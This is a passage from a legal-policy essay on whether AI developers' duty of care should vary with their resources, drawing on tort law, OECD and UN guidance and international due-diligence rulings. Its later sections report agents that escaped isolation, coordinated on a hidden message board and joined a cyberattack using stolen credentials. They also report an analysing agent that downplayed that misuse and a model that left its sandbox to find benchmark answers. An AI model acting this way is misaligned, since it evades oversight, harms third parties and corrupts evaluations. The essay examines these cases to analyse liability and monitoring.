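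The Hand formula can also show whether an evaluation is worth running. Suppose a test costs $1 million and has a 10% chance of revealing a flaw that the developer could fix for $10 million. Fixing the flaw would reduce the expected loss by $50 million, a net benefit of $40 million. The test is therefore worth 10% of $40 million, or $4 million, well above its price. But this assumes that the developer would fix the flaw. If its managers would release the model whatever the test showed, the test would protect nobody.

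Someone using these tests should also apply them to each addition to the monitoring budget separately. In the $20 million example, the first $5 million might avert $15 million of expected loss, and the remaining $15 million only another $10 million. The budget as a whole passes the Hand formula, but the remaining $15 million does not. A court that applied the formula to each part would require only the first $5 million. The British test would probably require the whole budget, because the remaining $15 million costs only 1.5 times the loss it averts.

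### Reasons to count resources

Large developers can often monitor at a lower cost per customer because they spread the fixed costs over more customers. Suppose that half of the $20 million is a fixed cost of building and updating the monitor, and the other half rises in proportion to the number of customers. A developer with a twentieth as many customers would pay $10.5 million. If its model also posed a twentieth of the risk, monitoring would avert only $1.25 million of expected loss. Because the cost would be 8.4 times the benefit, this developer would not have to monitor under the Hand formula, and probably would not have to under the British test either unless HSE regarded the risk to the public as high.

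Having few customers is a good reason to expect less monitoring from some small developers, but it doesn't depend on their wealth. The same reason would apply to a billionaire's private laboratory with few customers. The risk may also fall much less than the number of customers does. One customer may be enough to build a biological weapon, and criminals will probably prefer a capable model that nobody monitors. A small developer whose model attracts them might pose as much risk as a large developer, and would then need to take the same precautions.

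Expertise is another advantage that often comes with money, and American courts already expect experts to use what they know. But that expectation depends on their knowledge rather than their salaries, so courts would not lower it for a poorly funded laboratory founded by three leading security experts.

A developer that earns billions from a model benefits more from the risk it imposes on other people than one that earns little, so it seems fair to ask it to do more to protect them. Lord Wilberforce likewise expected more of a landowner with larger interests of his own at stake. But revenue is an unreliable measure of how much a developer benefits. A company that gives its model away to attract customers for another product may earn nothing from it directly, and a company with huge profits from advertising may lose money on AI.

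The fairness argument can be made more general by measuring burdens as hardship instead of dollars. Spending $20 million would hardly affect the rich developer but could ruin the poor one, so if B in Hand's formula stood for hardship, poor developers would be required to spend less. But the victims' losses would have to be measured the same way, or a court would just be moving the developer's hardship onto them. A family with no savings suffers more from a $50,000 loss than a wealthy family does, and a hospital that is short of money may not recover from an attack that a richer one could survive. Megaw was fairly consistent about this, since he would also have considered how well the neighbour could protect himself.

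Expensive precautions may also reduce competition. If only a few giant companies can afford them, those companies may end up alone at the frontier, with more power over prices and politics. A legislature can reasonably worry about this, and it can subsidise shared testing or exempt companies below a revenue threshold. Protecting competition is a weaker reason for a court to refuse compensation to an injured person, who would then bear the loss to keep the market competitive.

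### Reasons not to count them

An AI agent that deletes a hospital's records does the same harm whether its developer is rich or poor. Fea made a similar point about landowners in *Means Test Liability*, a 1983 article criticising *Leakey*. She warned that courts might treat an extremely careless owner with few resources more leniently than a richer owner who had taken great care. She also feared that making the duty grow with an owner's budget would discourage public bodies from maintaining parks and reserves.

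*Goldman* partly answers Fea's first warning, because Goldman had to pay for neglecting a precaution that cost almost nothing. Poverty would not excuse a developer that ignored an alert, left a password in a public file or gave an agent access it didn't need. It could at most excuse a developer for not taking expensive precautions. For frontier AI, that would still be a large exception, since round-the-clock monitoring and thorough testing are expensive.

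A more important objection is that a developer that can't afford a precaution can usually decline the activity that requires it. A taxi driver who can't afford to repair his brakes may not carry passengers. A poor developer could release a less capable model, sell only to customers it has checked, or build its product on a model that a richer company already monitors. Lord Wilberforce favoured leniency because the landowner had no such choice.

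HSE's guidance limits this argument. If a risky design is essential to a business, inspectors can't reject the design to stop the business from going ahead. A frontier developer might say that its whole purpose is to build the most capable model possible. But HSE expects such cases to be rare, and the business would still have to reduce the risks of its chosen design as far as is reasonably practicable. A developer that kept its powerful model on these grounds would therefore still have to monitor it.

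A developer that runs short of money can switch off a model on its own servers, although this may hurt customers who depend on it, but it can't recall a model whose weights it has published. Before releasing a model, a developer should therefore check whether it can afford years of monitoring and incident response. At that point it can still set the money aside or choose a safer way to offer the model.

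If a lack of money were an excuse, some companies would also restructure so that they could use it. A rich company could put its most dangerous model in a subsidiary with little money, then argue that the subsidiary couldn't afford to monitor it. A court could respond by counting the parent company's resources, but it would then have to work out who really controlled and funded the subsidiary.

Liability also gives poor companies less reason to be careful. Suppose the poor developer's assets are worth $100 million. If its model caused a $5 billion loss, the developer would go bankrupt, but it would lose only that $100 million. Cutting the annual chance of this from 1% to 0.5% would save the developer an average of $500,000 a year and the public an average of $25 million. On purely financial grounds, the developer would not pay $20 million a year for monitoring that achieved this. Excusing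 it in court would weaken an incentive that is already far too weak, so it makes more sense to require monitoring, or insurance that covers the possible loss, before such a developer releases its model.

A resource test would also need to define resources. Revenue can be misleading, because a start-up may have almost none while it spends billions of dollars from investors. The cost of developing the model is probably a better measure. If a developer spent $500 million on a training run but says it can't find another $20 million, or 4%, for monitoring, it seems to be putting other spending first.

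The case against counting resources is stronger for dangers that developers create themselves. Scale, knowledge and the risk itself explain most of the differences between developers' obligations that seem fair, and courts can consider all three without asking how rich a company is. Wealth alone also doesn't show that the rich developer should pay $40 million to avert $25 million of harm, since the same money might protect more people if spent on better backups for hospitals. The British test accepts some overspending to err on the side of safety, but the standard is the same for rich and poor companies.

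### Company size in UN and OECD guidance

Under the fourteenth of the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011), every company has a responsibility to respect human rights, regardless of its size. A company's measures for meeting that responsibility can vary in scale and complexity with its size and with the severity of its impact on people (Global NAPs, *Guiding Principle 14*).

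A company with 50,000 employees may need a formal committee, written procedures and a hotline to make sure that staff report problems. In a company of ten people, an employee can walk over to the director's desk. Both companies have to make sure that the director hears about a dangerous model, but the smaller one can do it with less paperwork.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, applies a similar approach to AI in its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*. It published the guidance on 19 February 2026, according to Petterson's *Analysis of the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*. The guidance is voluntary and covers suppliers, developers and users of AI. It expects small and medium-sized companies to carry out due diligence too, but acknowledges that they may have less capacity for it. Companies in the early stages of research, for instance,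 tend to spend their limited money on getting a product to market.

The OECD makes slightly more allowance for size than the UN principle does. It says that both the nature and the extent of due diligence should be proportionate to a company's size, its involvement in the harm and the severity of the harm. Under that wording, a small company may sometimes do less, rather than just do the same thing more simply. But the other two factors can outweigh size. A small developer whose own model could shut down hospitals would be closely involved in a very severe harm, so its size should reduce its obligations only a little. A small shop that uses someone else's chatbot to answer questions about opening hours could reasonably do very little.

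The OECD also encourages small companies to pool resources, within the limits of competition law, and larger companies to support the due diligence of the small companies they do business with. Pooling can change the result of a cost comparison. The developer with a twentieth of the customers had to pay $10 million in fixed costs and $500,000 for its own use. If twenty such developers shared one monitoring system, each would pay $500,000 towards the fixed costs and $500,000 for its own use, for a total of $1 million. That is less than the $1.25 million of expected loss that the monitoring averts, so even under the Hand formula, each developer would have to monitor.

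A court should ask what the precaution would have cost if the developer had used the cheapest effective option, including sharing it with other developers. A developer that could have joined an existing scheme could not rely on the cost of building everything alone. Test methods and lists of known attacks are fairly easy to share. Monitoring is harder to share because a shared monitor needs access to each company's customer traffic, and each company must still have someone available to stop its own model when an alert arrives.

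## How international law treats states with unequal resources

The idea that stronger parties owe more diligence is much older than the OECD's guidance. In the *Alabama* arbitration of 1872, about the warship that a British shipyard built for the Confederacy, the United States argued that a state's diligence should match "the dignity and strength of the power which is to exercise it". Britain replied that it owed only "such care as Governments ordinarily employ in their domestic concerns". The International Law Commission later wrote that the tribunal seemed to prefer the American definition. Britain had the world's largest navy, so it would have owed a great deal of diligence under a standard based on strength.

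International lawyers have had to return to this problem because states have such unequal resources. The United States and Nauru, a Pacific island with about 10,000 people, have the same basic duty not to let anyone use their territory to harm other countries.

### Knowledge and the means to act

Besson traces two conditions for due diligence through several judgments of the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court. The state must know of a danger and have the means to act on it. In *Tehran Hostages* (1980), which concerned the militants who overran the US embassy, Iran had both the knowledge and the means.

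*Corfu Channel* (1949) is the classic case on proving what a state knew. In October 1946, two British destroyers hit mines in Albanian waters, and more than forty sailors died. Nobody could prove who had laid the mines. The ICJ held that Albania must have known about them, because it kept a close watch on the channel. Albania's control of its waters did not prove this by itself, but it allowed Britain to rely on indirect evidence. Albania did not warn the ships, though even a small, poor state could have done so with almost no resources.

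A state with limited means can't excuse itself by arguing that its efforts would have failed. In 2007, the ICJ ruled that Serbia had breached its duty to prevent the genocide at Srebrenica, because it had considerable influence over the Bosnian Serb authorities and had not used it. The Court found this breach even though nobody had shown that using the influence would have stopped the killing, and for lack of that proof it did not award compensation. It reasoned that several states acting together might succeed even if none of them could alone.

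### How the required diligence varies

Every state must meet a minimum standard, which Besson describes as that of a "good government". Above that minimum, what a state owes depends on six factors. The table applies them to a chemical plant on a river that flows into a neighbouring country.

| Factor | A state owes more diligence if | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | it knew, or should have known, more about the danger | Inspectors have reported a leaking tank |
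| Capacity | it has more money, staff, technology or equipment | It has a trained emergency team |
| Control | it has more power over the source of the danger | The works is on its own territory, not abroad |
| Degree of risk | harm is more likely | The tanks are old and the river often floods |
| Severity | the harm would be worse | The chemicals could poison a city's drinking water |
| Vulnerability | the people at risk need more protection | Children live beside the river |

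Capacity is only one of the six, so a poor state can still owe a lot. Besson assesses capacity by looking at the means the state had, the means it would have needed, and the means a state in its circumstances could reasonably have had. A state that could afford inspectors but chose not to hire any would do badly on the third.

The duty also can't place a disproportionate burden on a state. Besson wants judges to find that limit by asking whether the state can justify what it did, given all the circumstances, rather than by comparing costs with benefits, as the Hand formula does. She also objects to courts that merely check whether a state completed the right procedures. Her approach allows for fairness between rich and poor states, but it makes the outcome harder to predict. It would give a small country planning next year's budget little help in deciding how many inspectors to hire.

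### What even poor states must do

In 2001, the International Law Commission completed articles on hazardous activities that may cause harm across borders. They are not a treaty, but international courts have relied on them. Article 3 requires a state to take "all appropriate measures" to prevent significant harm, or at least to minimise the risk. According to the Commission's commentary, the care required is proportional to the risk, and a small chance of a disaster counts as a risk.

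The commentary also says that the care expected of a state with a well-developed economy and advanced institutions is "different from States which are not so well placed". It doesn't specify the difference, but the context implies that richer states must do more. A state's economic level can't excuse it from the obligation altogether. Even a poorer state must provide "vigilance, employment of infrastructure and monitoring of hazardous activities", which the Commission considers natural for any government.

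In a June 2001 draft, the Commission asked poorer states for only "a minimal degree of vigilance". It cut "a minimal degree of" from the final version, which makes the minimum sound slightly more demanding. It also removed a paragraph that would have put a heavier burden of proof on the state where the danger arose. A neighbour that suspects poor monitoring therefore can't cite the commentary to make that state prove its diligence.

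The duty requires a state to take steps to identify risky activities, to continue doing so over time, and to keep up with changes in science and technology. Suppose two states each allow a pesticide factory near a border. The richer one has sensors on every drain and a laboratory that is open all night. The poorer one sends an inspector with a test kit every month and telephones its neighbour if the inspector finds a leak. The poorer state may well have met its duty, but it would not have if it had never inspected the factory.

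The commentary on Article 3 makes no similar allowance for the factory's owner. The Commission expects whoever runs a hazardous activity to pay for prevention, to the extent they are responsible for the activity. Another article requires the state to authorise the activity in advance and, if necessary, to end it when the owner breaks the conditions.

### Deep-sea mining and sponsors "of convenience"

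*Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011) gave less weight to a state's poverty. This advisory opinion by the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) concerned mining on the seabed beyond national jurisdiction, where a private company can mine only if a state sponsors it. Nauru had sponsored a company and wanted to know what it might have to pay if something went wrong.

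The Chamber advised that a sponsoring state must exercise due diligence to ensure that its company follows the rules, and that this responsibility is the same for developing and developed states. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea gives developing states certain advantages, but it does not lighten their responsibility as sponsors. The Chamber also worried that companies from rich countries would set up subsidiaries in poor ones "in the hope of being subjected to less burdensome regulations and controls". It called such host states sponsors "of convenience", a term similar to "flags of convenience" in shipping.

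ITLOS did allow for capability in one respect. The mining regulations require sponsors to take precautions against serious threats without waiting for full scientific certainty. This rule comes from the Rio Declaration of 1992, which says that states should apply it "according to their capabilities". The Chamber concluded that the requirements may be stricter for developed states. It added that they depend in each case on the state's scientific knowledge and technical capability in the relevant field. A middle-income country with an excellent oceanographic institute might therefore face stricter requirements than a richer country without one. The Chamber did not extend this allowance to the separate duty to follow best environmental practices.

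These conclusions are hard to fully reconcile. The Chamber also said that precaution is an integral part of due diligence, which every sponsor owes equally. Perhaps every sponsor must respond to plausible signs of danger, but how much research it must do depends on its expertise. The opinion partly supports this reading, because the Chamber said that any sponsor that disregards plausible indications of risk fails in its duty, even if the scientific evidence is still insufficient.

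The Convention mostly helps poor states in other ways, such as training, technology transfer and a share of the seabed reserved for them and for the international authority in charge of mining. None of these reduces the protection that other countries receive. Mining companies must also assess the environmental impact of their plans before getting approval, whichever state sponsors them. A company should guarantee that it has the money and technical ability to comply promptly with emergency orders. If it has not, its sponsor must take steps to make up for the missing guarantee.

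### The climate opinion of 2025

The ICJ took up differences in capability again in its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. Mayer (2026), in *The ICJ's application of customary international law to climate change mitigation*, explains that the Court set a "stringent" standard of due diligence because the risk is urgent and threatens every state. The Court also called a state's capabilities "a key factor" in determining the standard. These statements are compatible if a stringent standard means that each state must do a lot relative to its capabilities. A state is responsible if it fails to take all the measures within its power to prevent significant harm, and a rich state can take more measures.

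Some duties apply whatever a state's means. Every state has to regulate companies, monitor whether they comply and actively look for the scientific information it needs to assess the danger. Judge Xue stressed how much conditions vary between developed and developing countries, while Judges Bhandari and Cleveland wrote that these differences do not exempt any state from taking necessary measures consistent with its capabilities.

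The ICJ did not provide a formula for what a particular state owes. In 2019, the Dutch Supreme Court required the Netherlands to cut its emissions by 25% from their 1990 level by 2020, but few courts have followed it. Mayer thinks the ICJ was hinting at a different method, in which a court looks for signs that a state is making a serious effort. The court might ask whether the state has set targets, adopted policies that could meet them and assessed the effects of major projects. Repeated failures would create a presumption that the state was not diligent, which the state could try to rebut.

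This method relies partly on a state's own view of its fair share, so a court wouldn't have to work out exactly what a poor country can afford. But a state could set itself an easy target and meet it. Specific duties that every state shares, such as assessing the effects of projects, make this harder. The burden of proof does too, because a state that stays out of the climate treaties and doesn't cooperate in an equivalent way has to show that its policies comply with its obligations.

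### The Commission's current project

These rulings come from separate areas of law, and the International Law Commission is now trying to work out what they have in common. It took up due diligence as a topic in May 2025 and appointed Penelope Ridings to lead the work. Her first report, dated March 2026, reviews the concept's history and lists questions for the Commission to examine.

In *Statement on the First Report on Due Diligence in International Law*, Commission member Oyarzábal (2026) supports taking each state's abilities into account but doesn't want the standard to become completely relative. He also suggests that states ought to know more as technology improves. He warns that rules from environmental law may not suit other fields, and notes that an earlier International Law Association study group ended for lack of a workable method. Ridings has limited the project to the obligations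 of states, and Oyarzábal thinks the Commission still has to work out how those obligations relate to rules for private companies. Even a successful project may therefore not settle what AI developers owe.

### Whether the comparison works for AI developers

International due diligence doesn't bind AI developers directly. It can still guide lawmakers, but only where the reasons behind it also apply to companies.

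One reason to make allowances for poor states is that they can't avoid the dangers they have to control. A state has to govern its territory even if it has too few trained police, whereas a developer can choose not to train a frontier model, or wait until it can afford to monitor it. The seabed opinion fits this distinction, because Nauru chose to become a sponsor and its poverty counted for little. However, the Chamber based its view on the Convention and the risk that companies would seek sponsorship from poor states to avoid stricter rules, not on Nauru's choice. The Commission's commentary fits less well, because it makes allowances even for poor states that choose to permit hazardous industry. But a country can hardly do without industry, so its choice is less free than a developer's.

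A developer has less choice once its agent has escaped or other people have downloaded its model. It is then closer to a state with a danger on its territory, and nobody can require it to do the impossible. But this would not excuse its earlier decision to run or release a model it couldn't control.

States also differ from companies in that they are legally equal, and no government above them can license them or tax the United States to pay for Nauru's inspectors. A flexible standard allows one rule to bind all states. Legislatures can license, tax and subsidise companies, so a legislature can help small developers with money and doesn't have to let them take less care.

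Besson doubts that the standard transfers easily even to international organisations such as the UN, which have no territory or population of their own. She suggests basing their obligations on the tasks and powers their members have given them. A similar approach to companies would start from what the law allows them to do. A developer of any size with permission to release a powerful model to the public would need enough capacity to do that safely.

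Developers also differ from poor states in who pays for compliance. A poor state that spends more on inspecting factories may have less for hospitals, and its citizens did not choose to be poor. When a developer spends more on monitoring, most of the cost falls on investors, who chose to risk their money, or on customers. This argument is weaker for a university laboratory or a charity, but few of them train frontier models.

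In the Commission's scheme, a developer is more like the owner of the pesticide factory than like the state that permits it. The owner has to pay for prevention, and the state has to supervise. The articles would probably not cover much of the harm AI could do, since they are limited to the physical consequences of an activity. An explosion at a data centre would be covered if it caused serious damage across a border, but an AI agent's theft of money from foreign banks probably would not.

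### What lawmakers can borrow

The reasoning about sponsors "of convenience" applies almost unchanged to companies, since a rich company could hide its riskiest model in a poor subsidiary. It could also release the model from a country with weak rules, and equal duties within one country would not prevent that. Countries would need to agree on similar duties, much as the Chamber wanted the same standards to apply whichever state sponsored a mine.

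The link between diligence and control also applies to AI developers. According to Roma Tre University, a state's duty depends on its actual capacity to influence the source of a danger, and the duty can exist without full control. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can monitor every request and switch the model off, which is more control than most states have over a factory. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up most of that control, so it has to do more of its checking before release.

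The law on states also suggests that small developers should at least assess a powerful model before release, monitor it as far as they can, and respond to plausible signs of danger without waiting for proof. As *Corfu Channel* shows, even a party with few resources can usually give a warning. A small developer that discovers its model can break into a common type of hospital software may be unable to fix the problem, but it can tell the software's maker and the hospitals. Beyond that minimum, the seabed opinion supports the American courts' approach of expecting more from those who know more.

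Regulators could also copy the guarantee for emergencies by requiring a developer to show, before a release, that it has the staff, tools and money to stop the model and help repair any damage. A start-up could meet this requirement with insurance and a contract with a response firm. A developer that published the model's weights would find it much harder to meet.

Britain could rely on indirect evidence of what Albania knew because Albania controlled the waters where the mines lay. A developer similarly controls its logs and test results, so a court could infer that it knew about behaviour its monitors would almost certainly have recorded. A rule like the one for states outside the climate treaties could apply to developers that reject a widely accepted safety standard. They would remain free to use their own methods, but would have to show that those methods work as well as the standard.

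Finally, the ICJ's ruling on Srebrenica is a partial answer to developers who argue that holding back a dangerous model achieves little because a competitor will soon release a similar one. Serbia breached its duty to prevent genocide even though nobody could show that its efforts would have been enough. A developer's precautions may likewise be worth requiring even if they would not prevent a disaster on their own. If competitors' behavior were an excuse, no developer would have to take precautions. The analogy has limits, because the duty to prevent genocide is exceptionally strong and the ICJ did not order Serbia to pay compensation.

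## Comparing AI developers with richer and poorer actors

People who argue about what a developer should have done often point to what others did. A victim may say that a much smaller organisation would have caught the problem, and the developer may answer that every other lab has the same problem. Four such arguments are common, and each has one premise that people usually prove and another that they tend to leave out.

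| Argument | Premise people prove | Premise people leave out | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A poorer actor managed it | Someone with less money took the precaution | The richer developer's task was no harder, and the risk justified the cost | The richer developer should have taken it too |
| A poorer actor failed too | Someone with less money tried and failed | More money, access or time would not have helped | The richer developer is not to blame |
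| Everyone does this | Most of the industry omits the precaution | The industry's usual practice is careful enough | A developer that omits it has taken reasonable care |
| The leader does it | The leading company takes the precaution | Other developers pose the same risk and could take it at a reasonable cost | They must take it too |

### What six days of outside work proved

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI let three outsiders study how its agents had behaved. Two came from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and used about $400,000 of free AI credits from the company (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). They found that roughly 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000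 messages and files on the main message board. About 700 of the agents had joined the attack.

Three people pieced together the attack in under a week, at a cost OpenAI would hardly notice, but OpenAI lent them most of what they used. It gave them over a thousand transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning, and nine of its researchers answered their questions. It also let them use GPT-5.6 Sol without the filters that had at first blocked their work, and eventually let them process ten times as much text per minute. Their work therefore shows that OpenAI had the records and tools needed to reconstruct the attack. It doesn't show that OpenAI could easily have caught the attack as it happened, or what a poor organisation can do with its own means.

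The investigators also had the benefit of hindsight. For their last visit, OpenAI picked out 1,196 transcripts by searching for the message board's address, which nobody could have done before knowing the board existed. But this advantage was smaller than it looks, because OpenAI's staff had already seen agents leaving messages on a software server in May and June.

In some ways the investigators' task was easier than OpenAI's. They studied one known incident and answered seven agreed questions, none about how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. A live monitor has to pick out suspicious runs from thousands of ordinary ones, and someone then has to decide within hours whether to stop them. The investigators could also correct themselves, and they started with about 285 transcripts and substantially revised their report after each return visit.

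But reconstructing the plans of 1,200 agents takes far more work than noticing that agents are talking to each other when they shouldn't be. One agent wrote in its reasoning, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". A monitor that flagged that sentence would have given staff a good reason to pause the run.

The investigators spent about $300 in credits per transcript, and OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. Studying 20,000 agents that closely would have cost about $6 million in credits, which OpenAI could afford but many start-ups could not. A monitor that only looks for signs of escape should cost much less.

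The comparison supports only the claim that OpenAI could probably have noticed the message board in time with data and tools it already had. It doesn't show that OpenAI could have understood the whole attack as it unfolded, or prove by itself that OpenAI had to look. That obligation also depends on how great the danger was. OpenAI was running agents with strong hacking skills and had removed the filters that normally block hacking, so the danger was easily great enough.

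### When a poorer actor failed too

OpenAI could also use the investigation in its own defence, because the investigators struggled to review the transcripts. Albergotti (2026) estimates in *Humans can’t fight AI with AI* that the transcripts contained as much text as 10,000 novels. The investigators had to delegate most of the reading to AI agents, and one missed a large amount of data. Another played down an attacker's use of stolen credentials, partly because the attacker had "approval from the board", meaning the other agents on the message board.

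Independent experts with $400,000 of credits couldn't be sure what the agents had done. OpenAI could cite this to excuse its own staff for missing it, but only for difficulties that its greater resources couldn't have overcome. Unreliable AI analysis partly qualifies, because the investigators used one of OpenAI's own models and its staff would have had the same trouble with it. But Wijk and colleagues think a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, and OpenAI can afford many more researchers. METR has acknowledged that a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. This investigation had three people and six days, so what it missed is weak evidence of what OpenAI could have found.

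Another company's failure can help excuse a developer or count against it. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese lab Moonshot, escaped from a test sandbox and looked for a benchmark's answers online. The escape, which drew scrutiny in August, makes it more believable that such agents are hard to contain, but it would help excuse OpenAI only if the testers had taken the precautions that OpenAI could have afforded. It also makes later escapes easier for every developer to foresee.

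### Industry custom and *The T.J. Hooper*

Courts call the usual practice of an industry its custom. The leading American case on how much custom counts is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), the case about tugboat radios that Hand decided fifteen years before he wrote his formula in *Carroll Towing*.

In March 1928, the tugs *Montrose* and *Hooper* were each towing three coal barges from Virginia to New York. Around midnight, in fair weather, they passed the Delaware Breakwater, where they could have sheltered. A gale blew up the next day, and the last barge in each tow sank off the New Jersey coast. The weather bureau had broadcast forecasts of strengthening winds, but neither tug received them because their radios weren't working. The radios belonged to the masters, and the owner had neither supplied nor checked them.

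Only one company on the coast supplied its tugs with radios. Hand accepted that reasonable prudence is usually common prudence, so custom is evidence of what care requires. But he added that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and that the courts must decide in the end. A suitable radio was cheap and reasonably reliable, and it gave crews warnings they could get in no other way. The tugs were therefore at fault for not having working radios. The barges were also at fault, because they leaked and their pumps failed.

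Kierans and colleagues also conclude from these cases that voluntary standards such as NIST's AI risk framework may already carry legal weight, even if few companies follow them, because American courts consider what is reasonable and not just what is common.

Hand's best evidence came from four other tows heading north on the same coast, whose masters took shelter at the breakwater after hearing the morning forecast. Hand remarked that courts seldom have such evidence from impartial experts who faced the same circumstances. The masters of the *Montrose* and the *Hooper* hadn't heard the forecast, but that was no excuse, because they missed it only for lack of a working radio.

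Industry custom is usually stronger evidence against a company than for it. If most competitors take a precaution and stay in business, they have shown that it is affordable. If they all omit it, they may be saving money at other people's expense, which is especially likely when the people at risk have no influence over the industry. The barge owner had hired the tugs and could have insisted on radios, whereas Hugging Face had no say in how OpenAI tested its agents.

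When California sued, OpenAI replied that every major AI lab had identified the same challenge. Wijk and colleagues lend this some support by mentioning reports of similar message boards among other companies' agents. But OpenAI's reply is about a danger that labs share, not how they customarily deal with it. To rely on custom, OpenAI would have to show how other labs were monitoring their agents during hacking tests in July 2026. Even then, a court could find that all of them had been careless.

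Published safety policies give some idea of industry practice. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares those of twelve companies. All twelve describe safeguards for deployed models. Nine set conditions for halting deployment, and eight for halting development. Seven commit the company to tests that bring out a model's full abilities. A company may do more or less than its policy promises.

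Practice was also divided in *The T.J. Hooper*, and Hand said that when some have thought a device necessary, a court can at least say that they were right and the others "too slack". Taken literally, that would let the most cautious company set the standard for everyone. It makes more sense given that Hand relied on the device being cheap and the danger being serious.

### What the leader does

A leading company's precautions may address a risk that other companies don't pose. On ExploitBench, OpenAI's Astra scored 100%, while Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 32% in tests by British and American government agencies. K3 also did not take full control in any of 41 tasks involving Chrome's JavaScript engine, while the most capable comparison models did so in 20 on average, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Moonshot's duties for K3 therefore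 shouldn't automatically match OpenAI's for Astra.

The difference doesn't last long, however. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, compared open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones, which run only on servers their developers control. It found that recent open models perform about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier, as quoted in the newsletter Import AI (2026). Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. The gap is somewhat longer for tasks that take many steps.

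This suggests that a better yardstick for a follower is what the leading companies did about half a year ago, when their models had similar skills, plus what everyone has learned since. For instance, any developer now knows that agents can use a shared software server to communicate and escape, and checking one's own server for this takes few resources.

Small developers can often match the leader's protection with fewer people, for example by paying a security firm to answer alerts at night. Firms that modify other companies' models have a harder problem because they lack the original developer's access to the model. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) call these firms downstream developers in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*. A downstream developer can make a model more dangerous, possibly by accident, by improving its skills or weakening its safeguards. It may then know too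 little about the original model to find the dangers it has created. The original developer has that information but can't predict every change that thousands of other firms might make.

A hospital software company that retrains a model on medical notes can't repeat all the original developer's tests, and nobody should expect it to. But it can test the effects of its changes, such as by checking whether the model still refuses to explain how to obtain a chemical weapon. Williams and colleagues recommend placing duties mainly on the original developers, including duties to limit risky modifications. They also recommend targeted rules for downstream developers who can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

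### Moonshot's substitute for monitoring

Open-weight developers can't copy the leader's monitoring, because they give up most of their control when they publish a model's weights. A court or regulator should therefore look for other precautions these developers could have taken before release.

Moonshot changed the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3, in October 2026. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the company noticed the model getting steadily better at exploiting software flaws as training progressed. Moonshot traced this to security material in the general training data and to security tasks among the model's practice exercises. It removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

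The company then measured how the removals affected the model's ability to exploit recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and had three attempts to make the program run code of its choosing. A version trained without the removals succeeded on 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version on 81%. An attacker would care more about that 81% success rate than about the doubling of the failure rate from 9.5% to 19%. K3 had solved only 33.3% of the tasks.

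Removing data probably costs much less than years of monitoring, and it affects every copy of the model. But unlike monitoring, it can't identify a criminal or respond to a new kind of attack, and somebody who downloads the model could retrain it on the missing material. An attacker may also make many more than three attempts. A cheaper precaution is a fair substitute only if it reduces the risk by about as much, and removing data seems to reduce it much less. Moonshot deserves credit for publishing the comparison, because it lets outsiders judge how much the precaution achieved.

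Moonshot defends the release by comparing K3.1 Pro with other models. Baptista (2026) reports in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* that the company aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Moonshot says K3.1 Pro is behind closed models that have been public for at least three months, and that a rival open-weight model from DeepSeek scores higher on Moonshot's test, at 85.7%. It also says an open model helps defenders, such as people who check old software that rarely gets a security review.

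The comparison with closed models is about skill, but risk also depends on safeguards. A closed model that is better at hacking may be less dangerous if its developer watches for misuse and bans the people responsible. The DeepSeek comparison is fairer in that respect, since neither company can monitor copies of its model that others run. But it works only if DeepSeek acted carefully in releasing its model. If Moonshot simply assumed so, it would be relying on industry custom.

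### When competitors do less

Some safety frameworks allow a developer to relax its safeguards because of what competitors do. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, says the company may adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that the risks have changed. It must also publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "more protective". In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

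Anthropic originally went further than most developers by committing to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level of danger. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company substantially rewrote this policy in February 2026, mainly because the risk depends on what all frontier developers do. The new policy, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, warns that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by one of the people who pushed for the change, says that earlier versions also let Anthropic revise key commitments if others didn't adopt similar ones. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in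 July has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

Google DeepMind made a similar reservation in the February 2025 version of its framework, warning that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

These clauses make some sense because, under the Hand formula, a precaution is worth only as much as the harm it prevents. Suppose a developer's filters stop 100 cyberattacks a year. A rival then releases an equally capable model without filters, and 90 of the blocked attackers switch to it. The first developer's filters now prevent only 10 attacks, so it might reasonably drop the most expensive filters. If the rival's model is weaker or harder to obtain, the filters remain more valuable.

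The same reasoning doesn't apply to a developer's own agents. If a rival's agents break into one hospital, the developer's agents are no less likely to break into another. A rival's carelessness may justify weaker filters against misuse, but it can't justify weaker monitoring of internal tests. It can't justify less evaluation either, because a developer has to test both models to know whether the rival's is as dangerous as its own.

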